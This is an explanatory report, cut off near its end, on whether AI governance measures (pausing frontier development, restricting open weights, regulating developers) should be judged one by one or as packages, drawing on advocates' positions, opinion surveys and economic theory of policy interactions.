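# Judging AI governance measures one by one or as packages: pausing, open weights and regulation

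## Which measures and packages are people arguing about?

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties and company commitments that shape how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have repeatedly argued over three questions. Should developers pause work on the most powerful systems? Should they be free to give those systems away for anyone to download? And how strictly should governments regulate the companies that build them? Campaigners and lobbyists tend to answer all three together, which makes it hard to tell whether an argument for one answer supports the others.

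### Models, weights and the frontier

An AI model is a program that developers train instead of writing line by line. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and that nobody can adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, while everyone else has to send requests to a company that has them.

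Open weights means a release in which anyone can download the trained weights and run or modify the model. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the appeal and the danger in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026. Such models cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them, so businesses and researchers gain a great deal. But developers can hardly apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are out. Scott Alexander gives the blunt version in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*: a developer may train a model not to hack, and anybody in the world can download it and retrain it to hack all day long. (Openness has degrees, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying them to demonstrated safety. A plain yes or no will do for now.)

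A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models count changes as new ones are released. When researchers and activists debated a pause in 2023, they took the frontier to mean, for example, any model trained with more computing power than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Smaller models and new uses could continue, perhaps under a regulator, as Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Developers have long since built more capable models than GPT-4.

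### Three stages at which policy can act

AI policy includes development rules, which cover how developers build and release models, and use rules, which cover what people do with them. In this report, a measure is a single policy action that a government or company could adopt without the others, such as a testing requirement or a limit on training.

A pause is any rule or commitment that stops or delays the development of more capable models, whether at one company or across the world. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a small pause, in which Anthropic would delay the initial stage of training its latest model (pretraining) from November to January to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei still calls pausing AI development in general "infeasible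 and undesirable." Yet in the same essay he asks for an industry slowdown, and for rules that block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. Such a rule is a conditional pause, which starts only when a model reaches a set level of danger and ends when its developer shows that it is safe.

The debate over open weights is about how models are released. The current fight began in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weights model that came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration weighed a response, including sanctions on Chinese labs that it suspected of copying American models through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. The industry answered with an open letter, hosted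 by Microsoft, against sweeping restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Regulation can apply at different stages. A draft federal bill, the GAAIA, would act on developers directly by requiring them to hire licensed outside auditors. The auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety plan and whether the plan is good enough to prevent a catastrophe. Illinois recently passed a law, SB 315, whose audits check only whether the company follows its plan, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A duty to test a model before release applies at the second stage, and a criminal penalty for making deepfake pornography applies at the third. Two people who favor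 "strict regulation" may therefore want quite different laws.

### The two familiar packages

A package is several measures that people propose, defend or vote on together. A position is the package that a person or group is known for supporting. Descriptions of the debate usually contain two positions. Sexton, in *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls the camps "doomers" and "accelerationists." The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reports that people often ask him "Are you a boomer or a doomer?" (Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, regards the question as badly oversimplified.)

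The doomers' package is to pause, restrict open weights and regulate strictly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, comes about as close as anyone to supporting all three. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Tegmark, its co-founder, sides with people who want binding safety standards like those for medicines, which companies may not sell until independent experts have approved them. The evidence for the institute's position on open weights comes from opponents. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) write in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that the institute wanted onerous obligations on open models and called these models a "significant risk to society."

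Other proponents leave the middle part vague. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty under which nobody may train a general-purpose system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety can be guaranteed. An international agency would approve large training runs and deployments, and developers would be liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. The proposal has no rule on open weights, but liability would still be a heavy burden on developers who release them, because they cannot control what strangers do with their models. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs alone. People could keep using today's AI applications.

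Alexander thinks this vagueness is typical. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that most AI safety organizations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights, and that the few whose proposals would rule them out treat that as collateral damage. If he is right, restricting open weights is often a side effect of the other two measures, and the camp's opponents have emphasized it more than its members have.

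The accelerationists' package is to build, release openly and regulate lightly. Ramaswamy and Perault state it for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. They want to regulate harmful use and leave open development alone, and they base their argument on the supply chain. One organization may train an open model, another run the hardware, a third build a service on the two, and a fourth sell the product. They say that when somebody gets hurt, the company that brought the product to customers is usually responsible, and that the original developer should not be liable for misuse further down the supply chain. They also warn against "bans in disguise," such as a law that requires developers to revoke licenses, which open-source developers cannot do.

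Ramaswamy and Perault want the government to regulate "lightly" but still to prosecute misuse, buy open-source tools and pay for shared computing resources. On the "build" part, Sexton quotes the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen, who has written that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political spending network. According to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), the network's backers hold that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and they want preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

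Political funding does not divide in quite the same way as the packages. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) describes a contest between Leading the Future and Public First Action, a group that supports AI guardrails and received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. Yet Anthropic's chief executive opposes both a general pause and a ban on open weights, so classing the company with the "doomers" because of its donations would misstate its position on two of the three measures.

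### Eight possible packages

The three choices are whether to pause AI development or keep building, whether to restrict open weights or allow them, and whether to regulate strictly or lightly. Together they make eight possible packages. In the table, "strict" means binding duties on developers, such as licenses, mandatory testing or outside audits. A dash marks a package with no obvious advocate.

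| Frontier development | Open weights | Regulation of developers | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Restrict | Strict | Future of Life Institute; PauseAI, in effect |
| Pause | Restrict | Light | — |
| Pause | Allow | Strict | — |
| Pause | Allow | Light | — |
| Build | Restrict | Strict | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal |
| Build | Restrict | Light | Some Trump administration officials, tentatively |
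| Build | Allow | Strict | Anthropic; China |
| Build | Allow | Light | Ramaswamy and Perault; Sexton |

Anthropic is the clearest supporter of a less familiar package. Amodei opposes banning Chinese open-weights models, arguing that American businesses are unlikely to attempt a cyberattack or a biological attack, so barring them from using the models would do little except protect American AI companies from competition. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and a block on sales of powerful chips to China. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

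China belongs in the same row as Amodei, although he regards its government as the most capable of the authoritarian threats. According to the Israeli news site Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), the Communist Party keeps tight central control over algorithms and content while it pushes the construction of AI infrastructure. Chinese companies also lead the world in open models, and Ramaswamy and Perault report that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. The Party and Amodei give the same three answers, but for almost entirely different reasons. They also differ in strictness, since the Party polices content and Amodei wants tests for catastrophic risks.

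In 2023, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing regime for AI and export controls, but they did not ask anyone to stop building. The "restrict" in their row is based on the reading of two opponents, Ramaswamy and Perault, that the controls could have affected open models disproportionately. The evidence for the next row is even weaker. Some officials in the Trump administration distrust open weights because the best ones are Chinese, but they have not asked for a full ban, and the White House's 2025 action plan encouraged open models.

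The top half of the table is nearly empty, partly because a government-enforced pause is itself a strict rule on developers. "Pause" and "light" therefore fit together only if companies pause voluntarily, or if the law stops frontier training and asks little else of them. Pausing while leaving weights open involves no such conflict, and a few people come close to supporting it. Alexander has written in favor of short, carefully tailored pauses and would allow open weights until something goes wrong. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also endorsed a July 2026 letter in which more than a thousand employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier." AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets that phrase as moderating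 when AIs above a given capability level are developed. Endorsing work on those tools falls short of endorsing a pause, so OpenAI has no row in the table.

Yes-or-no answers leave out a lot of detail. Sexton offers the Third Way memo as an alternative to both camps, with a "right to contest AI" in areas such as lending and more money for agencies that guard against rogue AI. But the memo also opposes licensing, slowing development, and legal limits on open source, so it is in the same row as a16z. Anthropic would change rows if a conditional pause counted as a pause.

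### One measure or the whole package?

Anthropic's row also depends on a judgment about what mandatory testing would do. Alexander reports that the industry expects open-weights models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. If that is right, a law that keeps dangerous models from release could stop the best open models without mentioning them. If a closed model fails the test, its developer can add safeguards, monitor how customers use it, and try again. Users of an open-weights model can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor what they do with it. The same testing requirement might therefore be a modest safety check for closed models and close to a ban on open releases.

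The merit of a measure may depend on the package it comes in, but governments mostly act as if it didn't. In the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, the economist Scott Wallsten complains that American officials make decisions about chip exports, military procurement and data center permits separately, under separate pressures, and that no framework exists for judging whether the results work together or conflict. If each measure can be judged on its own, this is untidy but mostly harmless, because anyone can assess the decisions one at a time and add up the verdicts. If measures have to be judged as a package, a government could make a series of individually sensible decisions and still end up with a bad policy.

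## Do opinions on AI policy really come in packages?

People who want to pause AI development usually want strict regulation too, and many who want neither also defend open weights. But people can arrive at the same set of opinions for reasons unrelated to how the measures affect one another, so this pattern doesn't show that the measures belong together.

### Shared beliefs and loyalty to a side

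One possible reason is that the opinions rest on the same underlying belief, which people can hold without joining any group. Someone who thinks that machines smarter than humans are a few years away and might kill everyone has the same reason to want a pause as to want mandatory testing. Someone who thinks such machines are decades away, or would be easy to switch off, will consider both measures a waste of money.

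The other possible explanation is loyalty to a coalition. People may take their view of a measure from their party, employer or friends, or oppose it because their rivals proposed it. They can then hold the whole package of opinions even if no single belief supports all of it. In that case, we can learn almost nothing about the merits of two measures from their having the same supporters.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by comparing people who expect the same things from AI but belong to different parties. If they still disagree about policy, beliefs about AI can't be the whole explanation. Researchers could also check whether support for two measures remains correlated after they account for people's beliefs. Better still, they could run an experiment in which some people see new evidence of danger and others learn that a camp they dislike has endorsed a measure, then compare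 how many in each group change their minds.

Open weights make a good test case because people who think AI is dangerous may worry more about misuse of open models or more about dependence on a few closed ones. They should split on the question if they form opinions only from their beliefs about AI, but mostly agree if they do so out of loyalty to a group.

In 2024, people who worried about existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, disagreed about open source. *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (Rinehart, 2024) describes about a dozen meetings with people loosely connected to a new AI interest group in Washington. Many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and existential risk motivated nearly all of them. Some thought open source made that risk worse, while others thought it could be a useful corrective.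 The sample is small and Rinehart favors open source, but loyalty is a poor explanation for disagreement among people who shared a fear and a social circle. Rinehart's list of open source supporters is also politically mixed, including both J.D. Vance, then a Republican senator, and Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden.

### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark thinks that opinions within the AI safety community come in packages. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, posted in October 2025, he divides the community into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely." Its members typically argue that somebody will inevitably build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), so their own company or country should get there first. Camp B doesn't want to race. According to Tegmark, Camp A also tends to favor voluntary commitments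 and corporate self-regulation, while Camp B tends to favor binding safety standards.

Tegmark's evidence is his own experience and two lists of signatures. People from both camps, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. A 2025 statement called for prohibiting superintelligence until developers can build it safely and the public wants it. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the US frontier companies to sign the second statement, and none did.

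Signatures are a poor guide to what people believe. Tegmark reports that someone at a top AI company would have signed the 2025 superintelligence statement but feared the professional consequences. A missing name may therefore reflect either a person's views on superintelligence or worry about how their employer would react.

People also asked Tegmark why the 2025 statement doesn't define its terms as carefully as a law would. He answers that the broad aim should come first and that experts can word the laws once there is political will for a ban, so he is in effect asking people to choose a position before its measures. His example is child pornography, where legislators worked out who counts as a child only after most people had agreed that some ban was necessary.

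A commenter who appears to work at OpenAI refused to sign for that reason, calling the statement "vague, hard to operationalize." The commenter wrote that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what it means to work on it as opposed to AI in general. The commenter also expected a prohibition to push development into secrecy, and considered transparency essential to safety. Another participant replied that the statement doesn't mention laws. In 1975 biologists observed a moratorium on recombinant DNA research through consensus alone, and AI researchers might do something similar.

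That reply answers the charge that signers are committing themselves to a bad law. But it also means we can't tell from a signature whether the signer wants a treaty, a statute or a professional norm, and the danger of secrecy probably differs a great deal among the three. The child pornography example is also probably weaker than it looks, because the hard cases there were at the edges of the definition, while the definition of superintelligence could decide whether ordinary frontier research is legal.

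### Does naming the camps harden them?

The most common complaint in the thread was about the title. LessWrong user Raemon agreed that Tegmark had found a real disagreement, but worried about "reifying the groups," or making them more real by naming them. Asking people which side they are on encourages them to think as members of a side. Another commenter added that two incompatible strategies don't imply two groups of people, because many of those involved are confused about a complicated field and could still change their minds.

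Tegmark's defenders thought the division was overdue. One argued that the label "AI safety" had grouped together people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who want to build it, though these aims lead to very different outcomes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a poster who shared Tegmark's argument concluded that most of the movement's money and influence was in Camp A, and wrote that they no longer really thought of themselves as an effective altruist. This is only one case, but Raemon was worried about disagreements over strategy becoming reasons to leave a group, as happened here.

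Others didn't fit either camp. One commenter proposed a Group C for people who doubt that anyone can either make superintelligence safe during a race or stop the race, and who therefore want to fund both efforts. Another called this group "fake," arguing that most people who claim to belong to it really support racing. A third held a similar view to Group C's. This commenter wanted ambitious global coordination, along with safety work in case the race continues, and didn't think a relatively responsible developer should stop on its own.

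The reply post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* gives the best account of how belief and loyalty might both shape people's opinions. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The plans are compatible, and people choose between them mainly by which they think is more likely to work, but they also talk mostly to people who agree with them. The post's author, a pessimist about making AI safe, suspects that some sincere supporters of Plan 2 avoid endorsing Plan 1 because they work alongside people who want the status of building superintelligence first. The author worries that asking these supporters "Which side are you on?" will push them closer to those colleagues.

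Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025), a commentary published the same month, describes a similar process across AI policy as a whole. It argues that "accelerationists" and "safetyists" are negatively polarizing, with each side increasingly defining itself by opposition to the other. It says safetyists obsess about the accelerationists' political spending groups, while accelerationists fret about SB 53, a California transparency law for frontier developers that the commentary considers fairly harmless and in many ways good. Meanwhile, the defenders of the status quo carry on, and the people who know most about AI policy miss much of what is happening. The commentary offers no data, but it points to a problem that opinion surveys would not detect. Loyalty may determine which measures people judge at all, as well as what they conclude about them.

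### One belief is not enough

A single belief about danger would not sort people into two packages, even if loyalty played no part. In 2023, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* proposed three groups: doomers, who fear extinction; boosters, who fear missing the benefits; and realists, who fear what powerful people will do with AI. Which groups agree depends on the question. Doomers and realists both think that too little regulation is the greater danger. Doomers and boosters both expect very capable AI soon, while many realists call this hype. Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a major concern now.

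A commenter on that post objected that the doomers don't agree with one another either, since their requests range from more research to shutting everything down. The commenter gave the example of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known doomer. Judging by their public statements, both consider AI very dangerous and differ mainly on how hard it is to make safe. So support for a pause may depend on how hard people think it is to make AI safe, as well as on how dangerous they think it is. But this doesn't hold for everyone. The safety researcher Rohin Shah has remarked that his view of pausing does not depend on his optimism about alignment.

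*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) traces many disputes to one belief, about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Different estimates lead to disagreements about urgency, funding and which regulations are proportionate. The paper looks at a different split, between people concerned with AI's present social harms and people concerned with future uncontrollable systems. But it also warns that many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype, and that conflict gets worse as people sort themselves into exclusive groups. Each group then has fewer "surprising validators," members whose support for a view from the other side helps their own side take it seriously.

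### What the surveys show

Among experts, beliefs about AI's dangers go together with opinions about when to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, about a tenth of those invited. Their answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, thought people had overstated the risks, and wanted AGI sooner. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent and wanted more caution. Respondents who wanted AGI "soon" rated their agreement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI at 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI built.

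Field did not ask about open weights or specific regulations, so the survey can't show whether the clusters extend to a whole package. Nor do people need to agree about the technology to agree about its governance. Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* found them split over where AI is heading but nearly unanimous that nobody is steering it. (Whether they would agree on who should steer is another matter.)

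The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey gives a more direct test because it measured two policy opinions separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 1,099 US adults, collected between May and July 2023. One scale averaged three questions about slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. The other averaged three questions about banning AGI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI. On scales from 1 to 7, average support was 4.79 for slowing development and 4.71 for bans.

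The two scales had a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is strong, but each opinion explains less than half of the variation in the other. Bullock and colleagues then tried to predict both opinions from other answers, which they added to the model in stages. The last column below shows how strongly the two opinions remained correlated after accounting for those answers.

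| What the model includes | Variation explained: slowing | Variation explained: bans | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics, political orientation, exposure to AI | 8% | 6% | 0.62 |
| Also trust in government, AI companies and AI | 28% | 20% | 0.55 |
| Also perceived risk | 46% | 46% | 0.37 |

Perceived risk, measured as the average answer to four questions about extinction and other harms, was the best predictor of support for both slowing and bans. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) in perceived risk was associated with an increase of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing and 0.59 in support for bans. Political orientation hardly mattered. Conservatives were slightly more likely to support bans, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the model included perceived risk.

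This is good evidence for the shared-belief explanation, with some limits. The remaining 0.37 could come from loyalty, from beliefs the survey didn't measure, or from a habit of agreeing with survey statements. Joining an anti-AI camp might also lead people to see more risk, rather than the other way around. Two of the three questions about slowing AI were about government regulation, so the scale can't distinguish wanting a pause from wanting strict rules.

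Party matters more among American officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI on most questions, but Democrats consistently supported more regulation. The coalition explanation predicts this pattern, but we would also expect it if Republicans trusted government less on every subject. The Democrats' preferences also included higher corporate taxes and stronger safety nets, which they might well want regardless of AI.

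Beliefs about AI seem to explain the change between the two surveys better. ChatGPT came out between them, and the share of officials who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for regulation rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, halving the gap between the parties.

In Germany, too, beliefs about AI left part of the disagreement unexplained. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, applied a Bayesian network to a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people. In this type of diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps predict the second, even after accounting for the other variables with arrows to it. An algorithm searches for the arrows that best fit the data, and researchers can then calculate how much of the variation in one answer each other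 variable explains.

About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI, so there was little disagreement to explain. Opinions on whether the EU's planned AI rules were too strict or too weak accounted for 32.9% of the variation in support, and voting intention for 13.4%. Fear of uncontrollable AI accounted for 87.7% of the variation in opinions on the EU rules, but only 0.4% of the variation in support for legal requirements. This seems to be because fear mostly moved people from thinking the rules appropriate to thinking them too weak, and more than 92% of each group supported legal requirements, compared with 73% of those who thought the rules too strict.

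Cremaschi and colleagues also built separate networks for people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity, including those who answered "both" in each. Voting intention accounted for 21.4% of the variation in support for regulation among people who saw a risk, but had no direct link to support among those who saw an opportunity. So people who shared a broad worry about AI still differed along party lines over whether to regulate it, which suggests that beliefs about AI don't fully explain their views. As with the American officials, though, a voter's party may reflect their general attitude to regulation rather than loyalty to the party's position on AI.

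### The survey nobody seems to have done

No published study appears to have tested whether opinions on pausing, open weights and regulation form packages. The usual methods would be factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many answers, and cluster analysis, which sorts respondents into groups. Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* uses the second method, but it sorts countries by the contents of their official plans. The most serious gap is on open weights, where worried people guided by belief should answer differently from those guided by loyalty. Rinehart's dozen conversations come closest to a test.

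The best surveys are also old. AIMS, the German survey and the second survey of local officials all took place between May and July 2023, more than two years before the Foundation for American Innovation described AI policy as polarizing. Loyalty may matter more now. If so, it has not simply followed the usual political divide, since *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, found that left-right ideology did not strongly predict how people wanted to regulate AI.

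## When does judging a measure on its own give the wrong answer?

Judging a measure on its own gives the wrong answer when the rest of the package changes its effect enough to reverse the verdict. Whether two measures belong in the same package depends on what happens when a government adopts both.

### Interactions between measures

Suppose somebody can put a number on how well things turn out. Let V(S) be the outcome when the set of measures S is in force. V(none) is then the outcome with no measures, V(A) the outcome with measure A alone, and V(AB) the outcome with both A and B. The interaction of A and B is

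V(AB) − V(A) − V(B) + V(none).

The interaction between two measures is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. If it is zero, you can assess the measures separately and add up the results.

Here is an invented example, in which V is an index of harm and lower numbers are better.

| Measures in force | Harm index |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| A only | 90 |
| B only | 85 |
| A and B | 55 |

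A alone removes 10 points and B alone removes 15, so someone who assessed them separately would expect the two together to leave 75. They actually leave 55. The interaction is 55 − 90 − 85 + 100 = −20. Because V measures harm, the minus sign means that A and B together reduce harm by 20 points more than the sum of their separate reductions.

Whether the interaction changes the decision depends on how large the measures' drawbacks are. Suppose A's drawbacks are as bad as 12 points of harm and B's are as bad as 20. Neither is worth adopting alone. Together they remove 45 points of harm and their drawbacks equal 32, so a government that assessed them one at a time would reject both and miss a package worth adopting. If A's drawbacks equalled only 5 points and B's only 8, the government would adopt both anyway and would only underestimate their benefits.

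The number of possible interactions grows quickly. With K measures, as *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) notes, there are 2^K − 1 separate effects and interactions to estimate. The three yes-or-no choices about pausing, open weights and regulation give seven: three separate effects, three interactions between pairs, and one among all three. Ten measures give 1,023. Separate assessment is exact for every possible package only if every interaction is zero. (In a particular package, interactions might also cancel out by luck.)

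Whether two measures interact also depends on the scale used. If A cuts harm by 10% and B cuts whatever remains by 15%, the index falls from 100 to 76.5. Adding their separate effects would give 75, so on the index they interact by 1.5 points. But each measure has the same percentage effect with or without the other, so an analyst who works in percentages would call them independent. Two people who agree on the effects can therefore disagree about whether the measures interact because they use different units.

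The cleanest way to measure an interaction is a factorial experiment, in which researchers randomly assign some subjects to A, some to B, some to both and some to neither. Statisticians have long argued about how interactions affect such experiments. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), Jerzy Neyman concluded that the design works very well if there are no interactions. Frank Yates thought that arguments against using it when there are interactions were self-defeating, since no other type of experiment can assess interactions.

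Interactions between treatments are hard to measure. In an experiment with four equal groups, which get neither treatment, only the first, only the second, or both, researchers need about four times as many subjects to estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect of one treatment. They often assume instead that the interaction is zero. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) reviews 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017, and finds that 19 used an analysis that ignores interactions. Ignoring them makes effects easier to detect if the interactions are zero, but leads to incorrect inferences if they aren't. Governments can rarely assign laws at random, so they know even less about how their measures interact.

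### Reinforcement, redundancy and conflict

The numbers in the next table are also invented. As before, A alone leaves 90 points of harm and B alone leaves 85. Only the figure for adopting both is different.

| Relationship | Harm with both | Interaction | Adding A when B is in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 55 | −20 | Removes 30 points |
| Independence | 75 | 0 | Removes 10 points |
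| Redundancy | 85 | +10 | Changes nothing |
| Conflict | 95 | +20 | Adds 10 points |

Someone who studied A on its own would reach the same conclusion in all four cases, and would be right in only one.

*Policy mixes outperform standalone measures in advancing emissions reductions*, by Scott and Stechemesser, includes several real examples from climate policy. A subsidy can be redundant when a government also caps emissions by issuing a fixed number of allowances. If the government subsidizes wind farms, power companies need fewer allowances, but other companies can use the spare ones, so total emissions stay the same. A carbon tax doesn't have this problem, because polluters pay the same price per tonne whatever else the government does. So the same subsidy could be useless alongside a cap but useful alongside a tax. The European Union has tried to fix this problem in its own cap with a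 reserve that automatically reduces the supply of allowances when other policies lower demand.

Policies can also conflict, since an extra policy can push emissions toward unregulated sources and so increase the total. As an example of policies reinforcing each other, Scott and Stechemesser cite simulations of home heating in France. These suggest that combining a ban on gas boilers with subsidies may make carbon neutrality more likely and reduce the overall cost.

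The order in which a government adopts its measures can matter too. V(S) depends only on which measures are in force, so it can't represent a case where adopting A before B has a different result from adopting B before A. Such cases probably exist. Scott and Stechemesser report that people who think earlier climate policies brought benefits are more likely to support higher carbon prices. A government may be able to pass an unpopular measure if it adopts a popular one first, but it might lose office if it starts with the unpopular one.

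### How much credit does each measure deserve?

In the first example, the two measures together remove 45 points of harm, whichever one the government adopts first. A removes 10 of those points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it is unclear how many of the 45 we should attribute to A.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed an answer in 1953, for a game in which several players produce something together. His method takes every order in which the players could join, works out what each one adds on joining, and averages the results. In the example, A gets (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points and B gets (15 + 35) / 2 = 25, which add up to 45. This amounts to giving each measure its separate effect plus half of the interaction. For n players, Weisstein, in *Shapley Value*, gives the share of player i as

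φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [V(S with i) − V(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the players in S come before i in a random order.

The Shapley value is a reasonable way to share credit, but it can mislead anyone who is deciding what to do. A government that adopts A alone removes 10 points of harm, and one that repeals A while keeping B adds 30 back. Neither should base its decision on A's Shapley value of 20. To calculate that value, an analyst also needs to know the outcome of every possible package, and anyone who knew that could pick the best one.

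### The theory of the second best

A reformer who knows none of these numbers may still have a good idea of the ideal package. But adopting only the parts of it that are available now can make things worse, as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956.

Economists had worked out the conditions for an ideally efficient economy, in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. One condition, for example, is that prices equal the cost of producing one more unit. The conventional advice was to satisfy the conditions wherever possible, even if other parts of the economy violated them. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if a constraint rules out one of the conditions, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable." The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) describes the result as a shock to economists in general.

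*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) gives an example with three goods, where the ideal policy is to tax none of them. Suppose the government cannot remove a 100% tax on the first good, also taxes the second, and leaves the third untaxed. Abolishing the tax on the second good would follow the ideal policy for that good, but it would encourage people to buy too much of it in place of the first. In one version of the model, the best tax on the second good is about 26%, and abolishing any tax of up to 61% leaves people worse off.

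The same thing can happen with A and B if we change one number in the first example, so that A alone raises harm from 100 to 110. B alone still leaves harm at 85, and the two together still leave it at 55. A is then harmful on its own but removes 30 points once B is in force. Someone who wants both measures should oppose A until B has passed, even though A belongs to the best package.

Economists disagree about how often this happens. The theorem doesn't apply where two parts of an economy don't affect each other. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, accepts this but says he knows of few cases where it has been shown. Arnold Harberger argued in 1971 that the problem was manageable, because a policy change matters only where it affects activities that are already distorted, and he thought these were few. Lipsey puts the share of distorted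 activities at close to 100%. He also says that someone would have to establish case by case how far a policy's effects spread.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng offered advice for people who don't know how measures interact. He considered a government that follows the ideal rule in one market and then learns of a distortion somewhere else. It should probably now depart from the rule, but it doesn't know in which direction. Ng assumed that each further step away from the best setting does more damage than the last. A wrong guess would then do more harm than a correct guess would do good, so the government should stick to the ideal rule.

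Lipsey replied that real governments rarely start from the ideal rule. If they have no more reason to expect improvement from moving in one direction than the other, Ng's argument implies that they should keep their current policies. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the argument to recommend sweeping reform. It is weaker when a policy is so extreme that almost any move toward the ideal would probably help, because one direction is then more likely to be right than the other.

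Others have found the whole theory unhelpful. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article from the Cato Journal, grants that it may be useful for blackboard demonstrations but denies that it can advance the analysis of public issues. Lipsey's practical advice is more modest than this criticism suggests. He considers it impossible for governments to calculate the best policy for the whole economy, and he recommends piecemeal changes with limited goals, such as cutting a pollutant by a given amount at the lowest cost, with a rough estimate of the obvious side effects. The theorem does imply that a measure's place in an ideal package is not enough reason to adopt it now.

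### Designing a package on purpose

Transport researchers have tried to turn these ideas into a procedure. Givoni and colleagues (2013) define a policy package as "a combination of policy measures designed to address one or more policy objectives." They add that designers choose the combination to make the individual measures more effective, and that they also try to limit unintended effects or make the measures more legitimate and feasible. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning, because a campaign group's list of demands would not qualify unless somebody had chosen the items for their combined effect.

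Justen, Fearnley and colleagues (2014), in *A process for designing policy packaging*, adopt that definition and divide the work into six stages:

1. Define the objectives, and set targets that someone can measure.
2. List the available measures, map their likely causes and effects, and choose the primary measures, which address the problem directly.
3. Assess the measures together.
4. Add, remove or adjust measures, then return to the third stage if necessary.
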